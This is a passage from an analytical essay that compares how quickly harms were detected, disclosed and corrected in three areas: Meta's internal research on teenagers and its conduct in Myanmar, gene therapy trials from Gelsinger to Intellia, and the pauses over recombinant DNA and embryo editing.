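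The objection to the method is partly valid, because people who quit Facebook for a study know they have quit, and the published trials have the same weakness. But Meta knew this when it designed the study, and doubts about a pilot are normally a reason to run a better test. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, asked colleagues whether media coverage could really explain the whole effect. One researcher wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison.

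Mercury probably matters less as evidence about Facebook than the headlines suggested. The lawyers' account of the pilot omits the number of participants and the size of the effect. Outside economists had already published a similar result in January 2019, and the 2020 trial found only a small improvement. The greater loss was the unfinished month-long study of Facebook and Instagram, which could presumably have produced results by 2021. No large experiment on Instagram alone appeared until April 2025.

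In December 2020, a few months after the pilot, the US Senate asked Facebook in writing whether it could determine if heavier use by teenage girls was correlated with signs of depression. The company answered "No", and said the same about anxiety. The districts' lawyers call this a lie. The answer could be accurate on a narrow reading, because the quoted Mercury result is not specific to teenage girls, and asking teenagers what Instagram does to them does not measure a correlation. But the company had the data and staff to find out, and its answer gave senators no indication that it had just stopped an experiment on the subject.

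Meta worked with outside academics on the 2020 election trial and agreed that it could not block publication, a power it had kept in Mercury. One employee had worried that Meta would look like the tobacco companies if it withheld bad results and they leaked.

### The 2021 leak

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to Congress and the press. The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on them in September 2021, and one of the first covered the 2019 Instagram research. About two weeks later, Instagram paused its plan for a version for children under 13, which state attorneys general had already opposed. This was the quickest response in the sequence, though the product had not yet launched.

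Meta was slower to change the products that teenagers already had. It introduced Teen Accounts on Instagram in September 2024, three years after the leak. The accounts limit who can contact teenagers and what teenagers see, and they let parents set time limits. Child safety experts and some former employees call Meta's safety features little more than window dressing, according to the Associated Press article *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

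The leak does not seem to have made Meta more open. The company published some of the leaked slides with annotations that played down their findings, and the researchers who had written the slides complained privately that Meta was making them look incompetent. In 2023 Meta began following 4,000 American teenagers through a school year, but only after senior leaders had resolved a dispute involving the company's lawyers. One employee didn't want a catchy acronym for the study because it would make the study sound more interesting if it leaked. Early results showed that 28% of the teenagers had trouble controlling their Instagram use. According to the districts' lawyers, Meta has never disclosed the results.

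### The cases of 2026

The plaintiffs attacked the design of the platforms, such as autoplay and endless feeds, to get around internet companies' immunity for what their users post. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. The judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, and both companies appealed in July. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) quotes Meta's reply that teen mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app".

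The jury did not have to decide whether Meta was right about teenagers in general. Social media could have harmed Kaley badly even if it has no effect on the average user, and a verdict for Meta would not have shown that its apps are safe. There are also too few verdicts to estimate how often juries find harm. The next two plaintiffs chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims (Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). Two more teenagers settled with Meta in October and with Snap on 2 November, during jury selection (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

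The school districts' case has followed the same pattern. According to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against the big technology firms, all four companies had settled the first district's claim by May, although they had picked that case to go to trial first. The next district, Tucson, is due to go to trial in January 2027. Settlements compensate plaintiffs sooner, but they mean that nobody tests the evidence in court.

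The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for knowingly harming children's mental health and concealing what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. In August a judge added $567 million and compared the harm to pollution from a factory. He ordered Meta to display warnings, hide "like" counts from minors by default and limit under-18s to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. He left autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations unrestricted because Meta's competitors use them too. The order has no deadline and applies only in New Mexico, and Meta said it would appeal (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*).

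In October, a separate New Mexico case resulted in a $25 billion penalty against Meta for misleading Facebook users about privacy and the handling of hate speech. Meta is appealing that penalty as well. Neither penalty measures how many people the company harmed.

The largest change came from a settlement that Meta reached eight days into a trial in Oakland. Meta agreed to pay nearly every US state and territory up to about $17 billion in total, without admitting wrongdoing. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms, which needed the court's approval. Under-18s get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 am, and only a parent can lift either. Meta must also offer them a feed that isn't personalised by an algorithm.

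*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the agreement deals with competitors by making about $5 billion of the money due only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent obligations. If they do, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour and the night block gets longer. This agreement, too, allows infinite scroll.

It is too early to call any of this an effective correction. The psychologist Sonia Livingstone told Huamani and Schuettler that researchers don't know which features do the most harm, and that the combination probably matters more than any single one. A two-hour limit might work very well, or teenagers might give a false age, as many Australian children did. The correction lag for the harms in Instagram's 2019 surveys is about seven and a half years so far, and it will keep growing until somebody measures an effect.

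### Facebook in Myanmar

From about 2013, journalists, researchers and local activists warned Facebook that people in Myanmar were using it to stir up hatred of Muslims, including the Rohingya minority. Facebook spread quickly there once phone connections became cheap, around 2014, and for most users it effectively was the internet. In July 2014, a false rape accusation circulated on Facebook and helped set off riots in the city of Mandalay, in which two people died. In early 2015, Facebook had only two reviewers who could read Burmese.

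In August 2017, after attacks by a Rohingya armed group, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission considered an estimate of 10,000 deaths conservative. Its 2018 report called Facebook a useful instrument for people spreading hate and described the company's response as slow and ineffective. The mission did not determine how much of the violence Facebook caused. The army planned and carried out the campaign, and hostility to the Rohingya is much older than the platform. The mission also regretted that Facebook could not provide figures on hate speech in Myanmar, which outsiders needed to judge whether the company's response was adequate.

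On the day the mission announced its findings, in August 2018, Facebook banned 20 people and organisations, including the army's commander-in-chief. In November it published an assessment it had commissioned from BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights. The company agreed that before 2018 it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence. By then it was building a team of about 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers. It reported that it had found 63% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar before any user complained, up from 13% in late 2017.

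That last figure shows that Facebook got better at detecting hate speech, but not that people in Myanmar saw less of it, because it leaves out everything the company missed. Facebook still acted too late. If the Mandalay riots count as the first credible sign of harm, the worst violence came three years later and Facebook's main response a year after that. The disclosure lag was close to zero because the riots were public and activists had told the company directly, so a whistleblower would have had little to add.

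Deploy-then-fix relies on users to report what goes wrong, so the company needs staff who can read the reports. Hiring Burmese speakers in 2014 would have cost Facebook very little. They might not have prevented any of the deaths in Myanmar in 2017, but no later correction could reverse those deaths.

### What shortened the delays

For teenagers' mental health, the delay before the public could see the evidence depended heavily on how it got out.

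| Evidence | Meta collected it | Public by | Approximate delay | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern's note on addiction | Summer 2017 | November 2025 | 8 years | Discovery |
| Instagram surveys | May to October 2019 | September 2021 | 2 years | Leak |
| Project Mercury pilot | By September 2020 | November 2025 | 5 years | Discovery |
| Election trial with academics | Late 2020 | April 2025 | 4½ years | Academic publication |
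| Study of 4,000 teenagers | From 2023 | November 2025 | 2 years | Discovery |

The leak is the most likely to have saved time. Without Haugen, the Instagram surveys might well have come out about four years later, with everything else in the November 2025 brief. The leak may have saved more time than that, because without it the lawsuits that revealed Mercury might have come later or not at all. The states began investigating in 2021, after the newspaper reports, and the documents gave other plaintiffs a reason to sue.

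Legal discovery brought out more material than the leak but took much longer. It is hard to say how much time discovery saved, because Meta has shown no sign that it would have published Mercury. Working with outside academics guaranteed publication but was hardly faster, mainly because the researchers put their political results first. A contract with a publication deadline would have prevented that delay more cheaply than a lawsuit.

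Liability did more to get harms corrected than to get them disclosed. Meta accepted binding time limits almost five years after the leak, but only five months after the first jury verdicts. California was also considering new legislation, so the verdicts may not have been the only cause. If courts had been willing to hear such cases ten years earlier, Meta might have acted much sooner.

Meta had a financial reason to wait. According to one internal document, switching to an algorithmically ranked feed increased the time users spent in the app each day by 40%, and the company earns its money by showing them advertisements. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified in Oakland that Meta makes no money from people who step away from the product. A remedy that works by reducing use therefore costs the company revenue. The settlement alone may not change that incentive much. Spread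 over ten years, $17 billion is $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, although thousands of other claims are still open.

The brief may also encourage companies to follow the usual legal advice against putting dangers in writing. The districts' lawyers spend about 12 pages on what Meta knew, seven on TikTok, six on Snap and three on YouTube. Some of that difference probably reflects how much research each company did rather than how much harm it caused. However, the lawyers accuse Snap of "willful blindness", so ignorance is not a complete defence.

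The settlement partly addresses this by requiring Meta to give an independent auditor access to its staff, systems and raw data. The auditor will spend five years assessing whether the changes work, according to the Illinois Attorney General. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to draw up a plan to fix it, though the auditor's recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit that studies online platforms, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Attorneys general could therefore learn that the time limits are failing years before parents do.

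## Clinical trials of gene therapy and gene editing

Developers of gene therapies must first test them on a few volunteers, which social media companies never had to do with their products. In the United States, developers may not give an experimental treatment to anyone until an ethics board has approved the plan and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had 30 days to object. Most gene therapies add a working copy of a gene to a patient's cells, usually inside a modified virus called a vector. Gene editing changes DNA that is already there, often with a tool called CRISPR. Unlike embryo editing, the treatments in these trials alter only body cells, so patients' children do not inherit the changes.

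### How a trial limits exposure

A first trial usually enrols volunteers in small groups. Doctors give one group a low dose, wait, and raise the dose for the next group only if nothing serious happens. Volunteers must give informed consent, so researchers have to tell them about the known risks, including any found in animal studies. The trial plan also sets stopping rules, such as a level of liver damage at which dosing pauses, so that the company doesn't have to decide how much harm is acceptable while its share price is falling.

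The company has seven days to tell the FDA about an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the treatment may have caused, and 15 days for other serious unexpected reactions. The FDA can then impose a clinical hold, which stops the trial. In a 2025 statement, the FDA said it would halt any trial that exposed participants to "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury". To catch harms that appear late, the FDA recommends following patients for up to 15 years after treatment with products that edit DNA or insert themselves into it, and for up to five years after treatment with adeno-associated viruses (AAVs), which mostly do not insert themselves.

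Small trial groups limit how many people a harm can reach before somebody notices it, but they don't make the harm appear sooner. Stopping rules and holds shorten the time between finding a harm and correcting it. The duty to report means the regulator finds out quickly, though the public may not.

### Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. He had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency, in which the liver cannot properly clear ammonia from the blood. Diet and drugs kept it under control. According to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, he had little to gain from the trial and volunteered because the results might help others.

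The trial had six dose groups of three or four people, and the highest dose was 300 times the lowest, according to *Adenoviral Vectors for Gene Therapy of Hereditary Diseases*. Gelsinger was in the highest-dose group. His immune system reacted severely to the adenovirus vector, and he died of multiple organ failure four days after the infusion.

*CRISPR Gene Therapy* notes that two rhesus monkeys had developed similar fatal liver damage in earlier tests of the therapy. FDA inspectors found that the researchers had failed to report significant safety information and had not obtained proper consent. *Regulatory and Scientific Advancements in Gene Therapy* adds that the researchers had enrolled ineligible patients and changed the trial plan before the ethics board approved the changes. Critics also pointed to the researchers' financial interest in a good result.

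The dose groups limited the damage, since only 18 people took part. The other safeguards failed because the researchers did not follow them. If the results in monkeys or the unreported safety information count as the first credible sign, people had found the danger before Gelsinger received his infusion but failed to disclose it, much as at Meta. In January 2000 the FDA halted all of the university's gene therapy trials. Most trials elsewhere continued under closer scrutiny.

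### The leukaemias in France and Britain

Gene therapy's first clear success came from a French trial that also began in 1999. The trial treated SCID-X1, an inherited disease that leaves boys with almost no working immune system and usually kills them in infancy unless they get a transplant. Doctors took stem cells from each child's bone marrow, used a retrovirus to insert a working copy of the faulty gene, and returned the cells to the child. Nine of 11 children improved dramatically, according to *Current Advances in Retroviral Gene Therapy*. A British team ran a similar trial.

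Four of those nine children developed leukaemia three to six years after treatment, and so did one child in Britain. That is five of about 20 children in the two trials, and one of the five died.

A retrovirus inserts its genes into the cell's own DNA at a place doctors can't choose. The ends of this vector carried a promoter and an enhancer, stretches of DNA that switch genes on. *Development of Safer Gene Delivery Systems* explains that an enhancer can also act on genes some distance away. In four of the five children, the vector had landed in or just in front of *LMO2*, a gene that can cause leukaemia when it is active in the wrong cells. *LMO2 at 25 years* describes how the viral promoter and enhancer then switched it on.

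Researchers learned this by locating the vector's DNA in the leukaemic cells. In one French child it was in a part of *LMO2* that does not code for protein, and in another child it was about 3,000 DNA letters in front of the gene. Humans have roughly 20,000 genes, so insertions in or near the same gene in two children were unlikely to be a coincidence.

Animal tests might have revealed the danger. *Murine Leukemias with Retroviral Insertions at Lmo2* found that mouse leukaemias with insertions at this gene had other genetic changes closely matching those in the children's leukaemias. But researchers made that comparison after the children had fallen ill, when they already knew which gene to examine.

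The first French child developed leukaemia in August 2002. In January 2003, after learning of a second French case, the FDA halted all American trials that used retroviral vectors in blood stem cells. According to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*, the agency eased the ban in April after an advisory committee discussed safeguards.

Researchers then removed the enhancers from the ends of the vector. In a trial published in 2014, French, British and American doctors gave the new version to nine boys. One died of an infection he already had, and seven of the other eight recovered their T cells, the immune cells that the disease mainly affects. None had leukaemia, but doctors had followed the survivors for only about one to three years, and the earlier leukaemias had taken three to six years to appear. The boys' cells also had fewer insertions near *LMO2* and similar genes, which was better evidence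 of safety at that point. An American trial with a different type of vector, published in 2019, also found no leukaemia among eight infants in its early follow-up.

Even the original trials probably saved lives on balance, because most of the children would otherwise have faced a fatal disease or a risky transplant from a poorly matched donor. Gelsinger had no comparable reason to accept the risk.

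### Blood cancers after Skysona

Better vectors have not eliminated the danger. Skysona treats early cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys brain tissue in young boys. Its vector lacks the enhancers that older vectors had at their ends, but it has a strong viral promoter inside. According to BioSpace's *Bluebird’s Gene Therapy Skysona Under FDA Safety Probe for Hematologic Malignancies*, a study published in October 2024 linked blood cancers in seven boys to vector insertions in cancer genes and to the build-up of other mutations.

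When the FDA approved Skysona in September 2022, it knew that 3 of the 67 trial participants had developed a blood cancer. By July 2025, the number had risen to 10, or 15%, according to the FDA (2025). Because all seven new cases were among the same 67 people, the agency learned the size of the risk from longer follow-up rather than wider use. The cancers appeared between 14 months and ten years after treatment, so a trial with five years of follow-up would have missed some of them.

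The FDA (2024) announced an investigation in November 2024. About eight months later, it restricted Skysona to boys who have no matched stem cell donor. For them, the treatment may still be worth the risk, because the brain disease is usually fatal. But some boys developed cancer before Skysona had time to help them. The approval requires a 15-year safety study, and the FDA recommends monitoring patients for life, with blood counts at least every three months.

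### Liver failure after Elevidys

Elevidys treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which gradually destroys boys' muscles. It uses an AAV to deliver a shortened version of a muscle gene. According to NeurologyLive (2025), the FDA first approved it in June 2023 for patients who could still walk, and added those who could not about a year later, on condition that a further trial confirmed the benefit. (A later FDA press release gives the 2023 date for patients who could not walk, which appears to be a mistake.)

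The manufacturer, Sarepta, reported one death in March 2025 and another on 16 June, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA investigates patient deaths after treatment with Sarepta's Duchenne gene therapy Elevidys*. Both patients were teenage boys who could no longer walk, and they died of liver failure. Reuters reported that they weighed 70 and 50 kg and died within 90 days of treatment. The dose of Elevidys rises with body weight, so they received several times as much virus as a typical five-year-old would, which may have contributed to their deaths.

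More than 900 people had received Elevidys by then, according to a company statement in CGTLive (2025). At a risk of two deaths per 900 patients, or one in 450, a trial with 100 patients would have about an 80% chance of having no deaths. The risk was presumably higher among boys who could not walk, so a trial that enrolled more of them might have revealed it.

After the second death, Sarepta stopped supplying Elevidys for patients who could not walk. In July, journalists revealed that a 51-year-old man with limb-girdle muscular dystrophy had died in a trial of another Sarepta therapy. Pharmaceutical Technology reports that the company told investors only the following day. The therapy used the same type of AAV as Elevidys, and the man also appeared to have died of liver failure. On 18 July, the FDA halted Sarepta's trials for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy and asked the company to stop all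 shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused, then agreed a few days later. By 29 July, the FDA had allowed it to resume supplying patients who could walk, according to CHKD's *FDA Lifts Hold on ELEVIDYS for Ambulatory Duchenne Patients* (2025).

In November, about eight months after the first reported death, the FDA (2025) withdrew its approval for patients who could not walk, added its most prominent type of safety warning, and required Sarepta to follow 200 patients for at least a year. Supply to the most vulnerable group had stopped three months after the first death, and the second boy may have received his infusion during those three months.

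The FDA ordered the trials to stop, but for the approved product it began with a request, which the company was free to refuse and did. Approval seems to make it harder for a regulator to act quickly, although the regulator still has power over the drug.

### The hold on Intellia's trials

Intellia's treatment nex-z uses CRISPR inside the body to switch off a gene in the liver that makes transthyretin, a protein that can build up in the heart and nerves. On 30 September 2025, a man in his 80s received it in a late-stage trial. Tests later showed severe liver injury, and doctors admitted him to hospital. Intellia paused two trials on 27 October, and the FDA imposed a formal hold two days later, according to Clinical Trials Arena. The patient died on 5 November, and the company announced his death the next day.

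About 450 people had already received nex-z in the two trials. AABB's *FDA Places Clinical Hold on Intellia’s Gene Therapy Trials Following Patient Hospitalization* (2025) reports that the man's liver results met the trial plan's criteria for pausing. So Intellia was following a rule it had written in advance.

According to BioSpace's *Intellia Pauses Phase III ATTR Trials for CRISPR Gene Therapy*, Intellia had already reported a similar rise in liver enzymes earlier in 2025, and financial analysts at BMO called it a "non-concern". Intellia's chief executive later said that the man had a perforated ulcer and died after sepsis, and that fewer than 1% of patients in the larger trial had such severe enzyme rises. That account is plausible, though the company has an obvious interest in it, and it leaves real doubt about whether nex-z caused the death, but the liver injury is harder to attribute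 to another cause.

The FDA lifted the hold on the smaller trial in January 2026 and on the larger one in March. Intellia had agreed to monitor patients' livers more closely, update its guidance on steroids and exclude people with certain recent or severe heart problems, according to *FDA lifts hold on Intellia trial* in Becker's Hospital Review.

The changes are sensible, but it will take many more patients to show that they work. A few dozen patients without severe liver injury would be very weak evidence. Even among the next 300 patients, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no cases if the risk were still 1%.

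### What the treatments have achieved

In late 2023, British and then American regulators approved Casgevy, the first CRISPR treatment to reach the market. It treats sickle cell disease, in which misshapen red blood cells block blood vessels and cause severe pain. Doctors remove a patient's blood stem cells, edit them to restart production of the form of haemoglobin that babies have before birth, and return them after chemotherapy. In the trial behind the American approval, 29 of 31 patients went at least a year without a severe pain crisis.

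That is a very large benefit, but a trial of 31 patients is too small to rule out a serious rare harm. If a complication eventually affected 9% of patients, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance that none of the 31 developed it. Casgevy does not use a virus that inserts itself into DNA, so the leukaemias are a poor guide to its risks, but it also needs long follow-up.

Maddox (2026) reported in *Intellia touts 'paradigm-shifting' phase 3 data for one-time HAE treatment* that Intellia's other treatment that edits genes inside the body, for a disorder that causes dangerous swelling, met all the main goals of its late-stage trial.

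The quickest case is that of KJ Muldoon, who was born in Philadelphia in August 2024 with CPS1 deficiency. Like Gelsinger's disease, CPS1 deficiency prevents the liver from clearing ammonia, but KJ had a severe form that often kills in infancy. Doctors and researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and the University of Pennsylvania designed an editor to correct his particular mutation. They tested it in mice and monkeys, and gave him the first dose in February 2025, about six months after they began. After two more doses, he could eat more protein and take less medication. He went home that June.

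The team used tiny fat particles instead of a virus, so it could start with a low dose and repeat it. A viral vector usually provokes an immune response that rules out a second dose. The process was careful, but it involved only one patient, so nobody can say how often it would succeed. KJ will need years of follow-up.

### Approval on a plausible mechanism

Nobody can run a randomised trial of a drug designed for one infant. FDA officials proposed an alternative in November 2025, and the agency issued draft guidance based on it on 23 February 2026. Under this "plausible mechanism" framework, a developer must identify the specific genetic or molecular fault behind a disease and design a therapy that acts directly on it, according to AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026). In their original proposal, the officials also asked for good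 records of how the disease progresses without treatment, confirmation that the therapy had hit its target, and an improvement in patients' health.

The framework does not create a new approval pathway, and developers must still meet the existing legal standards, according to *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies*, a summary by the law firm McDermott. In mid-2026, the FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026) was still a non-binding draft.

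If every patient receives a different drug, harms will be harder to notice. Reactions to a shared component, such as the fat particles, should become apparent as doctors treat more patients. But if one patient's editor cuts DNA in the wrong place, the harm may occur only in that patient, and doctors would have nobody to compare him with. Regulators can also be too quick to assume that evidence about one product applies to the next. In early June 2025, about three months after the first Elevidys death became public, Sarepta announced that the FDA had given its AAV a special designation for technologies that can safely be used in more than one drug. The agency withdrew the designation in July, after two more deaths had become public, because the evidence was insufficient.

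### What caution cost

The review *Gene therapy* lists Gelsinger's death and the leukaemias among the setbacks that slowed the field. In December 2017, the United States approved Luxturna, a treatment for a form of blindness and the country's first gene therapy for an inherited disease. That was 18 years after Gelsinger died, and some people who might have benefited from gene therapy surely died or lost their sight in the meantime.

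Caution accounts for only part of the 18-year delay. The FDA eased its 2003 halt after about three months. Many early treatments did not work well. The vector in Gelsinger's trial reached only about 1% of liver cells, so the treatment would have helped patients little even if it had been safe. Much of the delay probably came from investors and researchers who left the field voluntarily, and from the years it took to build better vectors. Some of that work on vectors would have been necessary anyway.

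One could estimate the harm from a delay by multiplying the number of patients it kept from treatment by the benefit each would have gained, but that benefit is usually unknown because the trial that would have measured it was halted. Deaths during a delay are also hard to attribute to it because records list the disease as the cause, whereas investigators readily suspect the treatment when a patient dies after an experimental infusion.

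Regenxbio's gene therapy for Hunter syndrome, an inherited disease that can cause progressive brain damage in children, is a current example. In August 2026, the FDA halted testing for the second time that year after scans showed masses on the spines of five patients who had received the treatment three to six years earlier (Alvarado, 2026, *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy*). The company said that the masses were probably benign, that none of the five had symptoms, and that their mental abilities were stable or improving.

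It may take years to find out whether the masses are dangerous. The hold will have protected other children if they are, but otherwise it will have kept a useful treatment from children whose disease gets worse while they wait. Because the treatment uses an AAV, the FDA's general guidance would have allowed follow-up to end after five years, before some of these scans.

### Lags and numbers exposed

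| Harm | First human exposure | First reported case in people | Detection lag | First halt or restriction | People treated by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal immune reaction, OTC trial | 1997 | September 1999 | Over 2 years | September 1999 | 18 |
| Leukaemia, SCID-X1 trials | 1999 | August 2002 | About 3½ years | By January 2003 | 20 or so at most |
| Blood cancer, Skysona | 2013 | 2021 | About 8 years | 2021 | 67 at most |
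| Fatal liver failure, Elevidys | 2018 | March 2025 | About 7 years | June 2025 | More than 900 |
| Severe liver injury, nex-z | 2020 | Earlier in 2025 | Over 4 years | October 2025 | About 450 |

Each detection lag starts when the first person received the treatment, and in most cases that was not the person harmed. The lag for Elevidys ends with the first death. Doctors already knew the treatment could injure the liver, so the lag would be shorter if it ended with the first serious injury. For Skysona, the restriction counted is the 2021 hold on its trials, a year before approval.

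Disclosure was usually quick once a patient fell seriously ill. The exceptions were the safety information that Gelsinger's doctors failed to report and the death in Sarepta's other trial, which went undisclosed for a shorter time.

A halt protects future patients, but it does not repair a treatment or help people who have already had it. SCID-X1 is the only case with good evidence that a redesign reduced the harm, and that correction took about 12 years, counting to the 2014 results. However, few children were receiving the dangerous vector for most of that time. Most of the exposure to Elevidys came after the FDA had allowed the company to sell it.

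## Waiting for agreement on recombinant DNA, embryo editing and mitochondrial donation

The FDA could stop a gene therapy trial by ordering one company to halt. With recombinant DNA, embryo editing and mitochondrial donation, scientists or governments tried to hold back a whole field or country until there was some agreement on how to go ahead. Researchers had rules for recombinant DNA within about two years. Britain took more than six years to license its first clinic for mitochondrial donation. There is still no agreement on editing embryos to make babies, eleven years after leading scientists made agreement a condition of going ahead. These case histories can show why a particular process succeeded or failed, but they can't prove that others would go the same way.

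### The pause on recombinant DNA

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms, often so that bacteria will copy it as they multiply. In the early 1970s, they hoped to use these bacteria to produce drugs such as insulin, but feared they might accidentally create a new disease.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off some experiments. Berg told the magazine Discover that the group had identified only three kinds of experiment that deserved caution: putting drug-resistance genes into microbes that cause disease, toxin genes into bacteria that live in people, and cancer genes into organisms that live in people.

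In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what to do next. Most were American scientists, but companies and government agencies also sent people, and 16 journalists attended, according to Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*. After three days of argument they agreed to resume most of the work under graded containment. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) sets out the principle that the greater an experiment's estimated risk, the more barriers it needs. These can be physical, such as sealed laboratories, or biological, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants thought a few experiments were too dangerous to do for the time being.

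The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most academic biology in the United States, turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976 and could enforce them by withholding grants. Few laboratories could do the work at the time, and most of the leading researchers knew one another, so a few people could reach nearly everyone involved. Graded containment also made compromise easier. Scientists who thought the risk was tiny and those who thought it was serious could both accept strict rules at first if the rules could be loosened later based on evidence.

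Researchers soon found that the usual laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* survives poorly in the human gut. NIH scientists also put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and tried to infect mice with them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only basic precautions or were exempt. Testing the risks in this way is close to what Gans calls lab learning.

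Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to recombinant DNA experiments, but that doesn't show that the pause prevented one, because the original fears were probably exaggerated. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter proposing the pause and later called it a mistake. But the pause also held research back fairly little. It delayed some work by a year or two, or longer for the experiments under the strictest rules, and insulin from engineered bacteria still reached American patients in 1982.

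### What Asilomar left out

Critics complain that the scientists agreed so quickly because they had left out the hard questions. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda. The Soviet Union, which sent scientists to Asilomar, was by then building a secret weapons programme that later used genetic engineering, and an agreement about laboratory safety could not stop it.

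The Asilomar meeting also left out commerce, although company representatives attended. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how one early gene-transfer experiment both alarmed scientists and encouraged entrepreneurs. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the pause. Genentech, the company that first made human insulin in bacteria, was founded in April 1976, before NIH issued its guidelines. The guidelines bound only researchers with NIH funding, so companies followed them voluntarily.

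Nobody at Asilomar represented laboratory technicians or people who lived near the laboratories, and the public argument that followed was angrier than the scientific one. When Harvard planned a high-containment laboratory in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium and appointed a panel of residents to review the work. Within about five months, the panel recommended letting it go ahead with a few more safeguards than NIH required. Asilomar's organisers could therefore probably have included the public without losing much time, at least on the question of containment. It is much more doubtful that they could also have settled the ethics of altering human beings.

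### A condition that nobody could declare met

Scientists took up that question in December 2015 at an international summit on human gene editing in Washington. Its organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to edit embryos for use in pregnancy until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. (The Statement on Superintelligence later set a similar pair of conditions for AI.) The organisers didn't say how anyone would measure the consensus or who would declare that it existed.

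In February 2017 the US National Academies took a more permissive position in a report that would allow clinical trials of embryo editing for serious diseases, under strict conditions and only where there was no reasonable alternative. The report called for continued public discussion but did not require broad consensus first.

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, was by then preparing to edit embryos. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and tried to disable *CCR5*, a gene that many strains of the virus need to enter cells. The medical case was very weak, because clinics could already prevent the father's virus from infecting the child by washing the sperm, and the edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people. Twin girls were born in the autumn of 2018, and a third child was born from a second pregnancy the following year.

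The public found out on 25 November 2018, when the journalist Antonio Regalado reported on documents that He Jiankui's team had posted in a Chinese trial registry. He Jiankui was due to speak at the second international summit, in Hong Kong, that week. Within days the Chinese government ordered him to stop his work. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. It had to use that charge because China's 2003 rules against editing embryos for reproduction carried no criminal penalty. A 2021 amendment to the criminal law added a penalty of up to seven years in prison.

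### Whether the norm worked

The experiment was exposed within weeks of the twins' birth, much faster than anything in the social media cases. But several American scientists already knew something of He's plans. Some objected privately, and none went public. At least one learned of the first pregnancy in April 2018, about seven months before the experiment was exposed, and the twins' mother was pregnant for most of that time. In 2021, a World Health Organization committee recommended creating a confidential way to report such work.

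He Jiankui also wanted attention, and had hired a publicist, recorded videos and prepared a scientific paper. A clinic that edited embryos for paying clients would have good reason to keep quiet, so the speed of his exposure is weak evidence of how fast anyone would find the next case.

He Jiankui's breach became public within weeks of the twins' birth, but its exposure did not show whether the edits had harmed the children. The world has learned almost nothing from the experiment since. He Jiankui says the children are healthy, but no independent researcher has published an examination of them. In the twins, at least some of the edits appeared in only some cells, and any effects of this might take decades to emerge.

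There is better evidence that the norm deterred others. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced a plan to implant edited embryos, but he dropped it after Russia's health ministry called it premature. Nobody has confirmed another birth from an edited embryo. However, the norm had some enforcement behind it. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries whose policies they could classify prohibited implanting edited embryos, and none explicitly allowed it. The technique was also unreliable, which would have put off many doctors anyway. The norm probably prevented some harm, but it is impossible to say how much.

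The wait for agreement on embryo editing has so far done families little harm, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and use an unaffected one. Editing would mainly help the few who cannot produce such an embryo.

### From a condition to a moratorium

In March 2019 Berg and 17 other scientists and ethicists called for a moratorium on heritable editing, perhaps for five years. Their proposal clarified some points the 2015 summit had left vague. Once the moratorium ended, each country could decide for itself whether to allow it, but only after giving public notice, consulting other countries and establishing that its own society broadly agreed, which national authorities would judge. No international body adopted the plan.

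The organisers of the third summit, in London in March 2023, said that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time". In May 2025 three professional and industry bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. That year several American start-ups, including Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced that they would work towards editing embryos safely. They say they will do research first, which would not break a moratorium on clinical use.

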